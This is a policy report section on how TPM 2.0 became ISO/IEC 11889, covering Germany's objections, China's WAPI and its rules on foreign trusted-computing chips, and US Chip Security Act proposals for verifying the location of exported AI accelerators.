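If China does propose an algorithm, it may take less work to add than ML-KEM did, because the new commands for shared secrets are not specific to ML-KEM. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a profile can choose which algorithms these commands must support, and that the PC profile does not require them to support elliptic curves. A Chinese lattice scheme of similar size could probably use the same commands under a new algorithm number. A scheme with much larger keys, or a different way of signing, would need further changes to the library and perhaps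 to the hardware.

The timing still favours the NIST algorithms. Chip makers are now designing memory, interfaces and firmware around ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and a later Chinese algorithm will have to fit those designs. Until China has its own algorithm, a TPM owner who wants quantum-resistant attestation under TCG standards has to use American ones.

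## How TPM 2.0 became ISO/IEC 11889

Members of the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) decide what goes into its specifications. Countries get a vote only when the group submits a text to JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The TCG did this with TPM 1.2, which became a standard in 2009, and with TPM 2.0, which followed in 2015.

The Trusted Computing Group submitted both TPM 1.2 and TPM 2.0 through the Publicly Available Specification (PAS) procedure, in which national standards bodies vote on a specification that an outside consortium has already finished. China, Russia and the United States voted for TPM 2.0. Germany asked for it to be withdrawn, mainly because of concerns about who would control the chip.

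### The PAS procedure

Most ISO and IEC standards begin as a proposal, and a committee drafts and revises the text before the wider vote. A PAS submission skips those stages. ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2024* (2024) sets out the steps below. TPM 2.0 went through the same main steps a decade earlier, though some of the time limits may have differed.

1. An organisation that owns a specification applies to become a recognised submitter. JTC 1's participating members, the national standards bodies that have committed to take part in its work, decide in a 12-week ballot. Recognition lasts two years, and JTC 1 can then extend it by five years at a time.
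2. The submitter sends in its specification with a report on how the text meets JTC 1's criteria for quality, consensus, maintenance and fit with other standards.
3. ISO and IEC staff settle the copyright and check that the text does not plainly contradict an existing standard.
4. After eight weeks for translation, national bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment on the text, now called a Draft International Standard.
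5. If the comments go beyond editorial corrections, JTC 1 normally holds a meeting about them, at least ten weeks after circulating them. The meeting looks for consensus on each comment, and if it finds none, a majority of the national bodies present decides.
6. If the meeting changes the substance of the text, national bodies vote again, for eight weeks, on a final draft.

A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Microsoft's document format, Office Open XML, failed its first vote under JTC 1's similar fast-track procedure in 2007. National bodies could change their votes after the meeting on comments, and the format passed in 2008 with 75 percent of participating members in favour and 14 percent of all national bodies against, Quality Digest reported.

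ISO (2026) restated the rule that it does not count abstentions, or negative votes submitted without technical comments. A national body that opposes a draft therefore has good reason to write down its objections in detail.

Each country votes through one standards body. China's is the Standardization Administration, a government agency. Germany's DIN and America's ANSI are private organisations in which companies, officials and researchers work together.

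JTC 1 is responsible for maintaining the finished standard, but it can leave the work to the submitter if JTC 1's representatives can take part. This is meant to keep the international text and the consortium's text from diverging. The submitter may also ask that its text stay unchanged throughout the procedure. National bodies can reject a consortium's specification or negotiate over it, but the consortium can withdraw it at any point before publication, so it doesn't have to accept changes it dislikes.

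On 5 October 2026 ISO and IEC replaced the PAS and fast-track procedures with a single "Adoption Process". The new rules, in ISO/IEC (2026), keep a separate route for recognised submitters, so a consortium with a finished specification can still bring it to a ballot.

### The 2009 edition

JTC 1 adopted TPM 1.2 under the PAS procedure as ISO/IEC 11889:2009, in four parts dated May 2009. Trusted Computing Group (2009) announced the result that August. China's vote does not appear to be public.

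Without knowing how China voted in 2009, nobody can show that it changed its vote after the TCG allowed Chinese algorithms in TPM 2.0. In a popular account, China opposed a chip tied to RSA and SHA-1 and dropped its opposition after that change. China's restrictions on foreign TPMs fit this account but don't prove it, because a country can approve an international standard for a product that it restricts at home.

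### The 2015 ballot

The Trusted Computing Group submitted TPM 2.0 in 2014. National bodies commented on the draft that autumn, and a final draft followed in April 2015, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 11889-2* (2015). The group announced the approval on 29 June, and ISO and IEC published the standard on 15 December.

Trusted Computing Group (2015) names 23 countries that approved the final draft: Australia, Belgium, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Ghana, Ireland, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Lebanon, Malaysia, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

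The group listed only the approvals, and there seems to be no public count of votes against or abstentions. If the list is complete, there were at most seven votes against, because eight out of 31 would have exceeded the approval rule's limit of one quarter.

Germany is not on the list. In its comments on the first draft, it asked for the whole document to be withdrawn, so it very probably voted against that draft. On the final draft, it may have voted no, abstained or not voted. Absence from the list does not necessarily mean opposition, since India, Sweden and Switzerland are absent too.

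### Germany's objections

German officials had raised the question of control before the ballot. In August 2012 the federal government published a policy paper on trusted computing with four main demands: complete control by the device's owner, freedom of choice, a chip that is off at delivery, and privacy by design.

A year later, during the dispute over Windows 8, the BSI, Germany's information security office, wrote of a loss of control. It wanted users to stay free to run other operating systems and install the programs they chose, according to iTnews' *German infosec agency warns against Trusted Computing in Windows 8*. The BSI considered Windows 7, which worked with the older TPM, safe to use until 2020. It also accepted that people who prefer to leave security to a vendor could be safer with Windows 8 and a TPM. iTnews repeated fears that American intelligence had a back door into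 the technology, but gave no evidence of one.

In its comments of 8 October 2014 on the draft standard, Germany objected to particular parts of TPM 2.0 based on these concerns. For most of these objections, it proposed withdrawing the document.

**Control of the chip.** A TPM 2.0 is already on when the buyer receives the computer, and the firmware and operating system can use it at once. Germany wanted the chip completely off until the owner made an explicit and informed decision to switch it on. It also objected that the owner could not completely switch it off later. The draft let the computer's manufacturer decide whether to offer any way to disable the TPM.

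TPM 2.0 also divides authority over the chip among several "hierarchies", each with its own keys and its own password or access policy. TPM 1.2 had a single owner, whose password controlled its main functions. In TPM 2.0, the storage hierarchy is meant for the owner, and the endorsement hierarchy holds the keys that identify the chip. The platform hierarchy belongs to the computer's firmware, which the manufacturer writes. Firmware with the platform's authority can erase the owner's keys or disable the owner's hierarchy.

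Germany complained that some hierarchies were entirely outside the owner's control, and that firmware or the operating system could overrule the owner in others. The draft expected the operating system to set and manage the owner's passwords, but did not require this or say who must hold them. Germany wanted the owner alone to control the TPM unless the owner delegated control.

In its comments, Germany connected this to its constitutional law. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court had recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems. Germany doubted that a computer built around TPM 2.0 could be compatible with this right, and feared that its government's systems might come "under alien control".

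Privacy was a related concern. Under the 2009 standard, a buyer could count on a TPM to support anonymous attestation. TPM 2.0 made this support optional, but Germany wanted it in every TPM.

Germany pointed out that the TPM 2.0 library leaves the choice of commands to platform profiles, so a conforming chip might lack the commands its owner needs to control it. Many more kinds of chip would conform than before, and a buyer could no longer infer from the standard alone that a TPM had the protections of the older version.

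The draft also discouraged RSA keys shorter than 2048 bits without banning them, and it still allowed SHA-1. Germany expected some manufacturers to keep using weak algorithms because moving to stronger ones takes work.

Germany suggested that JTC 1's security experts write profiles for particular kinds of device, including at least one that would guarantee as much as TPM 1.2 had. That profile would explain how the owner keeps control, and certifiers could test products against the explanation. Germany also asked for an ISO/IEC standard setting out the security requirements for certifying TPMs under the Common Criteria at EAL4+, a fairly demanding level.

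Germany argued that TPM 2.0 differed so much from TPM 1.2, and was so much more complex, that a fast procedure could not give national bodies a proper consultation. It also said the TCG had not worked openly with SC 27, the JTC 1 subcommittee for information security, and it wanted another discussion of technical comments that German experts had made in 2012.

Germany also objected on procedural grounds. Standards are due for review within five years, and nobody had held a review ballot on the 2009 edition before the TCG submitted a replacement. Germany thought this alone was enough to reject the draft as a revision. It accused the TCG of letting the algorithms in the 2009 edition go out of date, and asked JTC 1 to question the group's status as a recognised submitter.

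Germany also wanted the 2009 edition to stay in force with proper maintenance. If TPM 2.0 replaced it, products certified to the old standard might no longer count as state of the art, even though they met the German government's requirements and TPM 2.0 products might not.

On this last point Germany got part of what it wanted. ISO/IEC confirmed the 2009 edition in February 2017, more than a year after the 2015 edition appeared, and then kept it available through 2025 to give users time to fit the 2015 edition to their "security and privacy objectives". That wording is close to Germany's concerns, but it does not prove that Germany's comments were the reason.

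### The replies, and what agility left unanswered

In the TCG's public response to the ballot, TCG president Joerg Borchert thanked JTC 1 for working with industry groups and said he hoped the wide support reflected recognition that TPM 2.0 was critical to security and privacy. The response did not address Germany's points.

In *Governments recognize the importance of TPM 2.0 through ISO adoption*, Microsoft praised the TCG's process as inclusive and said that an open public review had ensured "complete transparency of the specification". It called algorithm agility the most important improvement. It also said that the hardware requirements for Windows 10 let organisations tailor their use of the TPM, and that the PAS procedure offered a template for future security standards.

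Outside cryptographers corrected the anonymous attestation commands, so Microsoft is right that the text was open. Germany, however, complained about how its comments were handled, and publishing a draft does not oblige a consortium to act on the comments it receives.

Microsoft also wanted devices to be "secure by default", which conflicts with the demand for a chip that is off at delivery. Most people never change such settings, so a TPM that is off when they buy it will probably stay off. This is a good reason to ship the chip switched on, but a much weaker reason to deny the owner a way to turn it off completely afterwards.

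According to Germany's comments, the TCG justified the new design by saying that company IT departments needed to manage TPMs remotely. Germany found this implausible because those departments already own their machines. Ownership does not fully answer the TCG's point, since a company with ten thousand laptops may be unable to send someone to switch on each chip by hand. But Germany had the better argument about firmware that can overrule the owner, because an owner can manage machines remotely without it.

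Algorithm agility does not help with any of this. A TPM that used only algorithms designed by German cryptographers would still be switched on at delivery, and the manufacturer's firmware would still control the platform hierarchy. Germany had not asked for a national algorithm. A domestic chip would not have solved the problem either, since Infineon, a German company, already made TPMs.

Algorithm agility partly answered one complaint by letting the TCG replace ageing algorithms. But the same flexibility led to Germany's objection to weak algorithms. Because the library leaves the choice of algorithms to others, it can include both SM3 and SHA-1 without requiring either.

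This flexibility also made the ballot easier to win. JTC 1 was voting only on the library, not on the PC profile, which makes certain algorithms compulsory. China and the United States could therefore each approve the library without having to require the other's algorithms. Countries agreed on a common set of commands and left the harder question of which algorithms to require to documents outside the ballot. The official summary of ISO/IEC (2015) acknowledges that this approach "limits the guarantees provided by ISO/IEC 11889 itself".

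### The failure of WAPI

Nine years before the TPM 2.0 vote, China sought international approval for WAPI, its own security standard for wireless networks. Most of the industry was already using 802.11i, an American-backed standard for the same purpose. China submitted WAPI to a fast-track ballot in October 2005, alongside 802.11i, and voting closed on 8 March 2006. National bodies approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI.

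News reports give different counts of the vote. InformationWeek reported, based on documents obtained by the trade newspaper EE Times, that 22 percent of members supported WAPI and 86 percent supported 802.11i. These add up to more than 100 percent because members voted on each proposal separately and could approve both. TV Technology's *Chinese encryption technology rejected* reported that eight of 25 members, or 32 percent, had voted for WAPI.

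The reports most likely used different parts of the approval rule. JTC 1 counts only participating members' votes for the two-thirds test, but all national bodies' votes for the one-quarter test. Both reports would be right if, for example, 4 of 18 participating members and 4 of 7 other bodies had voted yes. WAPI failed on either count. It needed yes votes from two-thirds of the participating members, and if eight of 25 bodies were in favour, the 17 against were far more than a quarter.

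Some national bodies explained that they were concerned that China had developed WAPI behind closed doors, had not disclosed some of the technology, including security algorithms, and had made it incompatible with 802.11i. WAPI's cipher was SM4, then called SMS4, which China did not publish until January 2006, when the ballot was well under way. Foreign companies also complained about access to the technology, which was limited to 11 companies chosen by the Chinese government, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *China's Wireless Encryption Standard Rejected*. A foreign manufacturer would therefore have needed one of them as a partner.

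Chinese officials blamed "monopoly groups" in the industry and said that other countries' relations with the United States had influenced the vote. The Chinese group behind WAPI accused its opponents of dirty tricks. Lobbying was heavy, and some national bodies complained about it, but 802.11i also benefited from an established market and an open process.

SM4 thus failed in 2006 as part of WAPI, a rival Chinese system, and succeeded in 2015 as an option in TPM 2.0, a shared one. By 2015 China had published the algorithm in full, and manufacturers elsewhere were free to ignore it. Approving WAPI would have meant endorsing a second, incompatible way of securing wireless networks, with Chinese companies controlling access, while approving TPM 2.0 required much less of everyone. The comparison suggests that openness and optional algorithms help, but it cannot show how much each mattered, since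 WAPI lacked both.

### The third edition

ISO/IEC confirmed the 2015 edition unchanged in May 2021 and began another review in April 2026. The edition lacks all the changes the TCG has made to the library since 2015, including the commands for post-quantum algorithms. The PAS rules are meant to prevent this kind of gap.

A replacement edition is now being voted on. DIN, Germany's standards body, opened its project for the new edition on 29 May 2026, according to its *ISO/IEC DIS 11889-1* (2026). According to ISO/IEC's schedule, the 12-week ballot on Part 2, which defines the TPM's data structures, opened on 22 September, two weeks before the new Adoption Process took effect. The ballot should close around 15 December, and there is no result as of early December.

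ISO has not said publicly which version of TPM 2.0 the draft contains, but it is most likely version 185, which came out two months before DIN opened its project. If so, China's standards body is voting on a text that includes two American post-quantum algorithms and, as far as is known, no Chinese ones. The library would not require either American algorithm, so China could approve the text on the same terms as in 2015.

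Germany's main complaint about conformity still applies. The ISO/IEC summary of the new edition repeats the old summary's sentence about limited guarantees.

### What a yes vote commits a country to

A vote in favour approves the text of a standard but does not oblige a country to adopt it, buy chips that conform to it or let foreign companies sell them. Microsoft overstated the result in its headline about governments recognising TPM 2.0, since many of the voters were private standards bodies.

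After ISO and IEC publish a standard, each country decides whether to adopt it as a national standard. In the United States, the standards committee INCITS adopted the 2015 text as an American standard and reaffirmed it in 2024 (INCITS, 2024). Even after adoption, the standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

Russia voted for TPM 2.0 two years after Osborn and Challener reported that the country banned TPMs, so a vote to approve a standard can mean little in practice.

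International standards have some legal force through the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. A member may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as national security. The agreement also exempts specifications that governments write for their own purchases. These duties come with WTO membership, so they bind Germany as much as China, regardless of how each voted.

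A foreign TPM maker could therefore cite ISO/IEC 11889 when objecting to China's product rules, and China could reply that its national security required the rules. China's 2015 vote did not itself change any of the permit requirements that kept foreign TPMs out of its market.

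## What changed in the Chinese market after 2015

Between 2017 and 2023, China dropped most of the permits that had kept foreign TPMs out, while cutting government approvals in general. The new rules do not mention TPM 2.0 or the 2015 vote. Consumers and ordinary private companies in China can now buy computers with a foreign TPM 2.0 without a licence. But operators of critical infrastructure, including some government systems, must use products certified to Chinese standards, and that certification requires Chinese algorithms.

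### From permits to certification

In September 2017 the State Council abolished the permits for making and selling cryptographic products and the approvals for using foreign ones, according to Fu and colleagues.

The Cryptography Law, in force since 1 January 2020, replaced case-by-case approval with certification, which is voluntary for most products. Certification is compulsory for products that both affect national security, people's livelihoods or the public interest and appear in an official catalogue of network and security equipment.

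The 1999 regulations were not replaced for another three and a half years. Article 13 barred everyone from selling foreign cryptographic products, as Wu, Ma and colleagues point out in *Commercial Cryptography Export Compliance*. The revised regulations, in force since 1 July 2023, contain no such ban. They also forbid officials to force companies to transfer cryptographic technology or hand over source code, but do not specify whether a testing laboratory may ask for the code.

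Anyone who sells a product from the compulsory catalogue without certification risks confiscation and a fine of up to three times the proceeds. The regulations do not mention TPMs and leave the catalogue's contents to other documents, so a company that sells TPMs separately would have to check whether the catalogue covers them.

Foreign industry got part of what it wanted. DIGITALEUROPE had complained that the 2020 draft made certification compulsory for critical infrastructure, government information systems and networks at level three or above of the Multi-Level Protection Scheme. The corresponding article in the final regulations covers only critical infrastructure. DIGITALEUROPE had also asked China to accept tests by accredited foreign laboratories and to base its standards on international ones. The regulations instead require testing bodies to have the Chinese regulator's approval,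 and commit only to promoting "conversion" between Chinese and foreign standards.

### Importing a foreign TPM

Since 1 January 2021 importers have needed a licence from the Ministry of Commerce for four kinds of cryptographic product: encrypted telephones, encrypted fax machines, encryption machines and cards, and equipment for virtual private networks. TPMs are not on the list by name. The nearest entry is the encryption machine, which the State Cryptography Administration, the ministry and the customs authority define as a device whose main function is cryptographic computation. It needs a licence only if it meets two conditions:

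- It uses keys above a low minimum length, such as 64 bits for a symmetric cipher or 768 bits for RSA.
- It encrypts at 10 gigabits per second or more.

Any TPM 2.0 meets the first condition, but none comes close to meeting the second, because a TPM exchanges data with the computer over a slow serial connection. On a plain reading, a company can therefore import TPMs without a licence. The announcement also repealed the 2009 import catalogue, and it contains no rule like the old one on unlisted goods.

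Security chips appear only on the matching export list, and a chip needs a licence only if it serves a special field such as finance or policing, or if it reaches 10 gigabits per second or 50,000 signatures per second. A Chinese company can therefore most likely export an ordinary TPM as freely as a foreign company can ship one to China.

Consumer products are exempt from import licensing. According to Wu and colleagues, the regulator described these in April 2020 as products that people can get through normal retail channels for personal use and whose cryptographic functions they cannot easily alter. This covers a laptop from a shop but not a server, although the server's TPM is too slow to need a licence.

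If customs officers have evidence that goods may be on the list, they hold them until the Ministry of Commerce and the cryptography regulator decide. The ministry has 45 working days to answer a licence application, which must include the contract, a technical description and proof of who will use the product and for what.

### Which buyers can use one

Once a foreign cryptographic product is lawfully in the country, using it requires no further permit, Fu and colleagues write. The limits come from rules about the systems that buyers run:

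| Buyer in China | Imported TPM 2.0 without Chinese certification |
|---|---|
| Consumer | Allowed |
| Private company with an ordinary network | Allowed |
| Operator of a network graded at level two, three or four | May cause the network to fail its security assessment |
| Operator of critical infrastructure | Not allowed as part of the required cryptographic protection |

For graded networks, a national standard of 2019 tells operators to follow Chinese cryptographic standards and use products the regulator has recognised.

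The strictest rules took effect on 1 August 2025. The State Cryptography Administration, the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security require operators of critical infrastructure to use certified cryptographic products, and the regulator must also have reviewed the algorithms. Each system needs an assessment before it goes into service and at least once a year afterwards. An operator who ignores an order to correct a violation faces a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, and the responsible manager can also be fined. Purchases that may affect national security need a separate review. An operator who uses a product that failed or skipped that review faces a fine of one to ten times the purchase price.

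None of these rules excludes products for being foreign, and inspectors may not tell an operator which brand to buy. The obstacle for foreign products is certification. Fu and colleagues anonymously asked the cryptography authorities, the industry's standards committee and several testing bodies what would happen to a product without Chinese algorithms, and were told that it might well fail certification, depending on the experts' assessment.

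The written requirement for a TPM is firmer than that answer suggests. In its May 2020 certification catalogue, the State Cryptography Administration lists 22 kinds of product and specifies that they should use algorithms that meet national requirements, such as SM2, SM3 and SM4. The entry for trusted computing covers the TCM and its software, and certifiers test both against the Chinese TCM standards. A foreign company could try to have its TPM certified as a general security chip instead, but the same condition on algorithms would apply.

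### What computer makers ship

Server makers have been more cautious than the import rules require. Lenovo's *Enable TPM/TCM*, a page of one server's manual, says the built-in TPM is not supported for customers in mainland China. They can instead install an adapter card with a TCM or with a TPM from NationZ, the brand of Nations Technologies in Shenzhen. Another server's manual has the same restriction but allows any Lenovo-qualified TPM adapter. Both manuals are undated and may reflect the older rules.

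A Dell *PowerEdge* support article, last updated in August 2025, covers a "China-specific" NationZ TPM that does not work with an encryption function in VMware ESXi, which runs several virtual computers on one server. Dell suggests replacing it with another of its TPMs "if allowed by Chinese law". Two years after the ban on selling foreign cryptographic products disappeared, Dell, one of the world's largest server makers, still left its customers to find out whether they could use them. Dell may be cautious. It may also find it easier to sell one Chinese version to everyone than to ask each customer whether its systems count as critical infrastructure.

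Foreign chip makers seek Chinese customers. Infineon's Chinese-language site, for example, offers TPM 1.2 and 2.0 chips for network equipment and other devices (*OPTIGA™ TPM*). There seem to be no public figures for how many foreign TPMs, Chinese TPMs or TCMs are installed in China, so nobody outside the industry can measure how far the market has opened.

### Windows 11

Microsoft released Windows 11 in October 2021 and required a TPM 2.0, a requirement that a TCM did not meet. Ye reported in *How a banned encryption chip is stopping China from running Windows 11* that many PC users in China could not install Windows 11. One complained on the social network Weibo that Dell removed the TPM from laptops it sold in China to comply with Chinese policy.

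Microsoft had already exempted some customers from the requirement. Digital Trends reported that special-purpose systems, custom orders and machines with a customer's own version of Windows may ship without an enabled TPM if Microsoft approves. William Li, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, said that Microsoft was making such exceptions for China and Russia, according to Windows Central's *China can't run Windows 11 because foreign TPM chips are banned*. The exceptions did not cover ordinary consumers. TechRadar's *Microsoft’s plan for Windows 11 dominance still has a big TPM problem* also describes a workaround for enterprise clients.

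A Chinese PC can also meet the requirement in full, with either a TPM 2.0 from a Chinese maker or a firmware TPM. The firmware version is the most likely solution for consumers, because the old sales restrictions do not seem to have covered firmware and the current import list does not mention it. But Microsoft has not published how many Windows 11 computers in China meet the requirement in each way, or how many have a waiver.

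### Chips and software for both sets of algorithms

The best-documented Chinese TPM 2.0 is the NS350 v30 from Nations Technologies, a company in Shenzhen. *Security Target for Trusted Platform Module 2.0 NS350 v30* (Liu and Jia, 2024), the document that evaluators checked it against, lists RSA, AES, SHA-1, SHA-256, SHA-384 and elliptic-curve cryptography on two American curves. Western competitors' TPMs have the same algorithms. The document lists no SM algorithm.

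Adding the Chinese algorithms would not be hard for Nations. In late 2025 it introduced the N32S035, a security chip for connected devices that supports SM2, SM3 and SM4 as well as RSA, ECDSA, AES and SHA-2. Nations also sells the NS350 in China in some form. AMEYA360's *搭载国民技术可信计算方案NS350的兆芯新款服务器CPU KH-50000发布* (2025), a distributor's repost of Nations' own news, reports that the Chinese processor maker Zhaoxin launched its KH-50000 server processor together with an NS350 in September 2025. The announcement does not make clear whether that NS350 has the Chinese algorithms.

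Support in foreign products can be just as hard to establish. On Nvidia's developer forum, a customer asked whether the firmware TPM in the Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and other machines, supports SM2, SM3 and SM4. An automated reply found no mention of them in the documentation. The person who followed up quoted the release notes for version 1.83 of the TPM 2.0 library, without saying whether the Orin supports the algorithms. In that version, the Trusted Computing Group added SM2 encryption and decryption at the suggestion of members from its Greater China forum.

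That addition is good evidence that China contributes to the shared specification as well as adopting it. The Chinese TCM standard of 2020 had required SM2 encryption commands that the international text lacked, and Chinese members then got the function into the common library. Open-source developers also treat Chinese TPMs like any others. wolfTPM works with the NS350 and an older chip, the Z32H330TC, both from Nations (known abroad as NSING), according to wolfSSL's *wolfTPM supports NSING Technologies NS350*. However, wolfTPM's ability to send commands to these chips does not mean that it can use SM2 or that anyone trusts the chips' keys.

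### Who vouches for the keys

The ESXi problem on Dell's servers arose because the NationZ chips came without certificates for their endorsement keys, and ESXi needs one before it will trust an individual server. The chips supported the commands, and their algorithms were not the cause. Some later Chinese chips no longer have this problem on some models.

Each Nations NS350 chip generates five endorsement keys internally, three for RSA and two for elliptic curves. Nations controls both the server that issues the keys' certificates and the certificate authority's signing keys. Workers install the certificates during production in Chungli, Taiwan, and Suzhou, China. The certificates follow the Trusted Computing Group's template, so a verifier anywhere can read them. The verifier still has to decide whether to trust Nations, just as a Chinese verifier has to decide whether to trust Infineon.

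ISO/IEC 11889 does not list certificate authorities that everyone must accept, and the Chinese state makes this choice itself for related purposes. Under Article 29 of the 2023 regulations, the cryptography regulator plans and manages the "trust sources" for electronic certification, meaning the authorities at the top of the certificate chain. Electronic signatures and seals in government business must come from providers it has approved. These rules cover certificates for people and organisations, not TPMs, but a ministry that follows the same approach for its computers will not accept an endorsement key merely because a foreign manufacturer signed it.

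### Two chips and two governments

The NS350 v30, a Chinese TPM, and the NPCT7xx, made by the Taiwanese company Nuvoton, both implement revision 1.59 of the TPM 2.0 library, a later version of the text that became ISO/IEC 11889:2015. Both can conform to the standard because it leaves the choice of algorithms open.

Both also passed a security evaluation in France. The NPCT7xx's certificate runs until June 2027, according to the certificate search tool sec-certs (*Comparing certificates*). ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, certified the Chinese chip at EAL4+ in October 2024 for five years (*NS350 v30 (TPM Firmware 30.30.9220.9488)*, 2024). A Western government body was therefore willing to have a TPM from Shenzhen tested and to certify it, although no ministry, in France or elsewhere, is obliged to buy it.

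If the Chinese ministry's system counts as critical infrastructure, the ministry must reject the NPCT7xx unless Nuvoton obtains Chinese certification. The French certificate does not replace a Chinese one, because states have not worked out how to recognise each other's certificates. The chip would need Chinese algorithms to qualify, and the PC profile leaves these optional.

The American agency can turn down the NS350. US agencies must protect sensitive information with cryptographic modules validated under FIPS 140, a US government standard, and a French certificate does not count. Even if the chip had a FIPS 140 validation, the agency could decide not to trust it because its designers work in Shenzhen and its maker certifies its own endorsement keys. This case is weaker than the Chinese one because it rests partly on the agency's discretion rather than on a published rule about TPMs.

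The Chinese ministry could not use this version of the NS350 either, because it lacks SM2, SM3 and SM4. Nations would have to supply a different version of its own chip.

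## What the United States and China now ask of AI chips

China objected to who made the TPM and who chose its algorithms. With AI accelerators, the United States and China also disagree about what the chip should do. American lawmakers want proof that nobody has smuggled exported accelerators into China. Chinese officials suspect that the technology used to prove this would let the United States track or disable chips that China relies on.

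The functions under discussion are of three kinds:

- **Identity and integrity reports** show that a chip is genuine and runs firmware its maker approved. A TPM quote does much the same for a computer's software.
- **Usage or location reports** tell someone where the chip is or what work it is doing.
- **Limits on operation** slow or stop the chip unless it meets some condition, such as holding a valid licence.

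Usage and location reports depend on the chip's identity, because a location is worthless if the recipient cannot tell which chip sent it.

### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), S. 1705, dated 8 May 2025. A House version, H.R. 3447, followed that month. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs approved the House version on 26 March 2026, according to CBO's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

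Supporters then tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill, as Cooper and Burke note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the act and two related bills. His was the last approval congressional leaders needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). None of this was law by 7 December, when Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass it, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

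The requirement has loosened over time. Rep. Huizenga's office's *Chip Security Act* (2025), the original House text, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in every covered chip. A draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025) that August extended the deadline to a year but still required location verification. The version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered as an amendment to the House defence bill in June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, requires only a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The final defence bill may differ, but Huizenga's amendment accepts any of these:

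- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- regular statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks in which the chip answers a signal from a trusted server;
- any other method that Commerce finds convincing.

The company statements that the amendment calls "attestations" are assurances from people, not reports signed by a device. Only the location check requires the chip to do anything.

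The amendment covers data-centre AI chips that already fall under American export controls, and computers that contain them. It leaves out ordinary processors, network switches and anything not designed or marketed for data centres. It applies to exports to every foreign country but not to chips in the United States. An accelerator lawfully sold to a Chinese company would therefore need a security mechanism that the same model would not need in Texas.

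Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and make designers, sellers and distributors supply the information. It could also require a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering. CBO expects the House committee's version to add work for about ten full-time staff and to cost $12 million through 2031. With so few people, Commerce would have to rely mainly on what companies told it.

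The other two bills restrict sales and do not require chips to perform any function. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and would address Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. In November 2026, Commerce also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

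### Finding a chip by its reply time

The location check in Huizenga's amendment uses the speed of light. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a nonce. The chip signs it with a private key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so if the exchange takes time t, the distance d to the chip satisfies:

`d ≤ c × t / 2`

Here c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a valid answer after 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres. The nearest part of China is about 1,800 kilometres away, and an answer from there would take at least 12 milliseconds.

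A smuggler can make a chip appear farther from the server by delaying its answer, but cannot make it appear closer by speeding the answer up. Relaying the nonce through a computer in Malaysia does not help, because the signal still has to reach the chip and return. The smuggler would have to extract the chip's private key and put it in a machine near the server. The key used for location checks therefore needs the same protection as a TPM's endorsement key, including against a manufacturer that keeps copies.

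In practice, signals travel through fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light, take indirect routes and wait in network equipment. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. In fibre, that distance corresponds to a timing error of only a third of a millisecond. This accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not neighbouring data centres. A slow response does not prove smuggling, because network congestion would also cause one.

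The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia staff had privately assured him the tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Weeks later, Nvidia announced its own location system, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

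### What the bill leaves open on kill switches

A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, responds to critics by saying the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware.

Under Huizenga's amendment, nothing in the section may be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing or a location feature that needs physical changes to the hardware. The section does not forbid Commerce to require these things under another law, and the same list preserves the department's other enforcement powers. It also does not stop a manufacturer from adding a kill switch voluntarily.

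In the amendment's second stage, Commerce must study stronger mechanisms within two years of enactment, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. It may then require the ones it finds appropriate. The limits on what the section can direct would still apply, but a Chinese buyer would find no guarantee in the text that American chips will never have such functions.

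### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already offers reports of GPUs' identity, integrity and location through its Fleet Intelligence service. The owner of a data centre installs a program that collects each GPU's temperature, power use, workload, errors and software versions, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud. The program cannot change a GPU's settings, and Nvidia publishes its source code.

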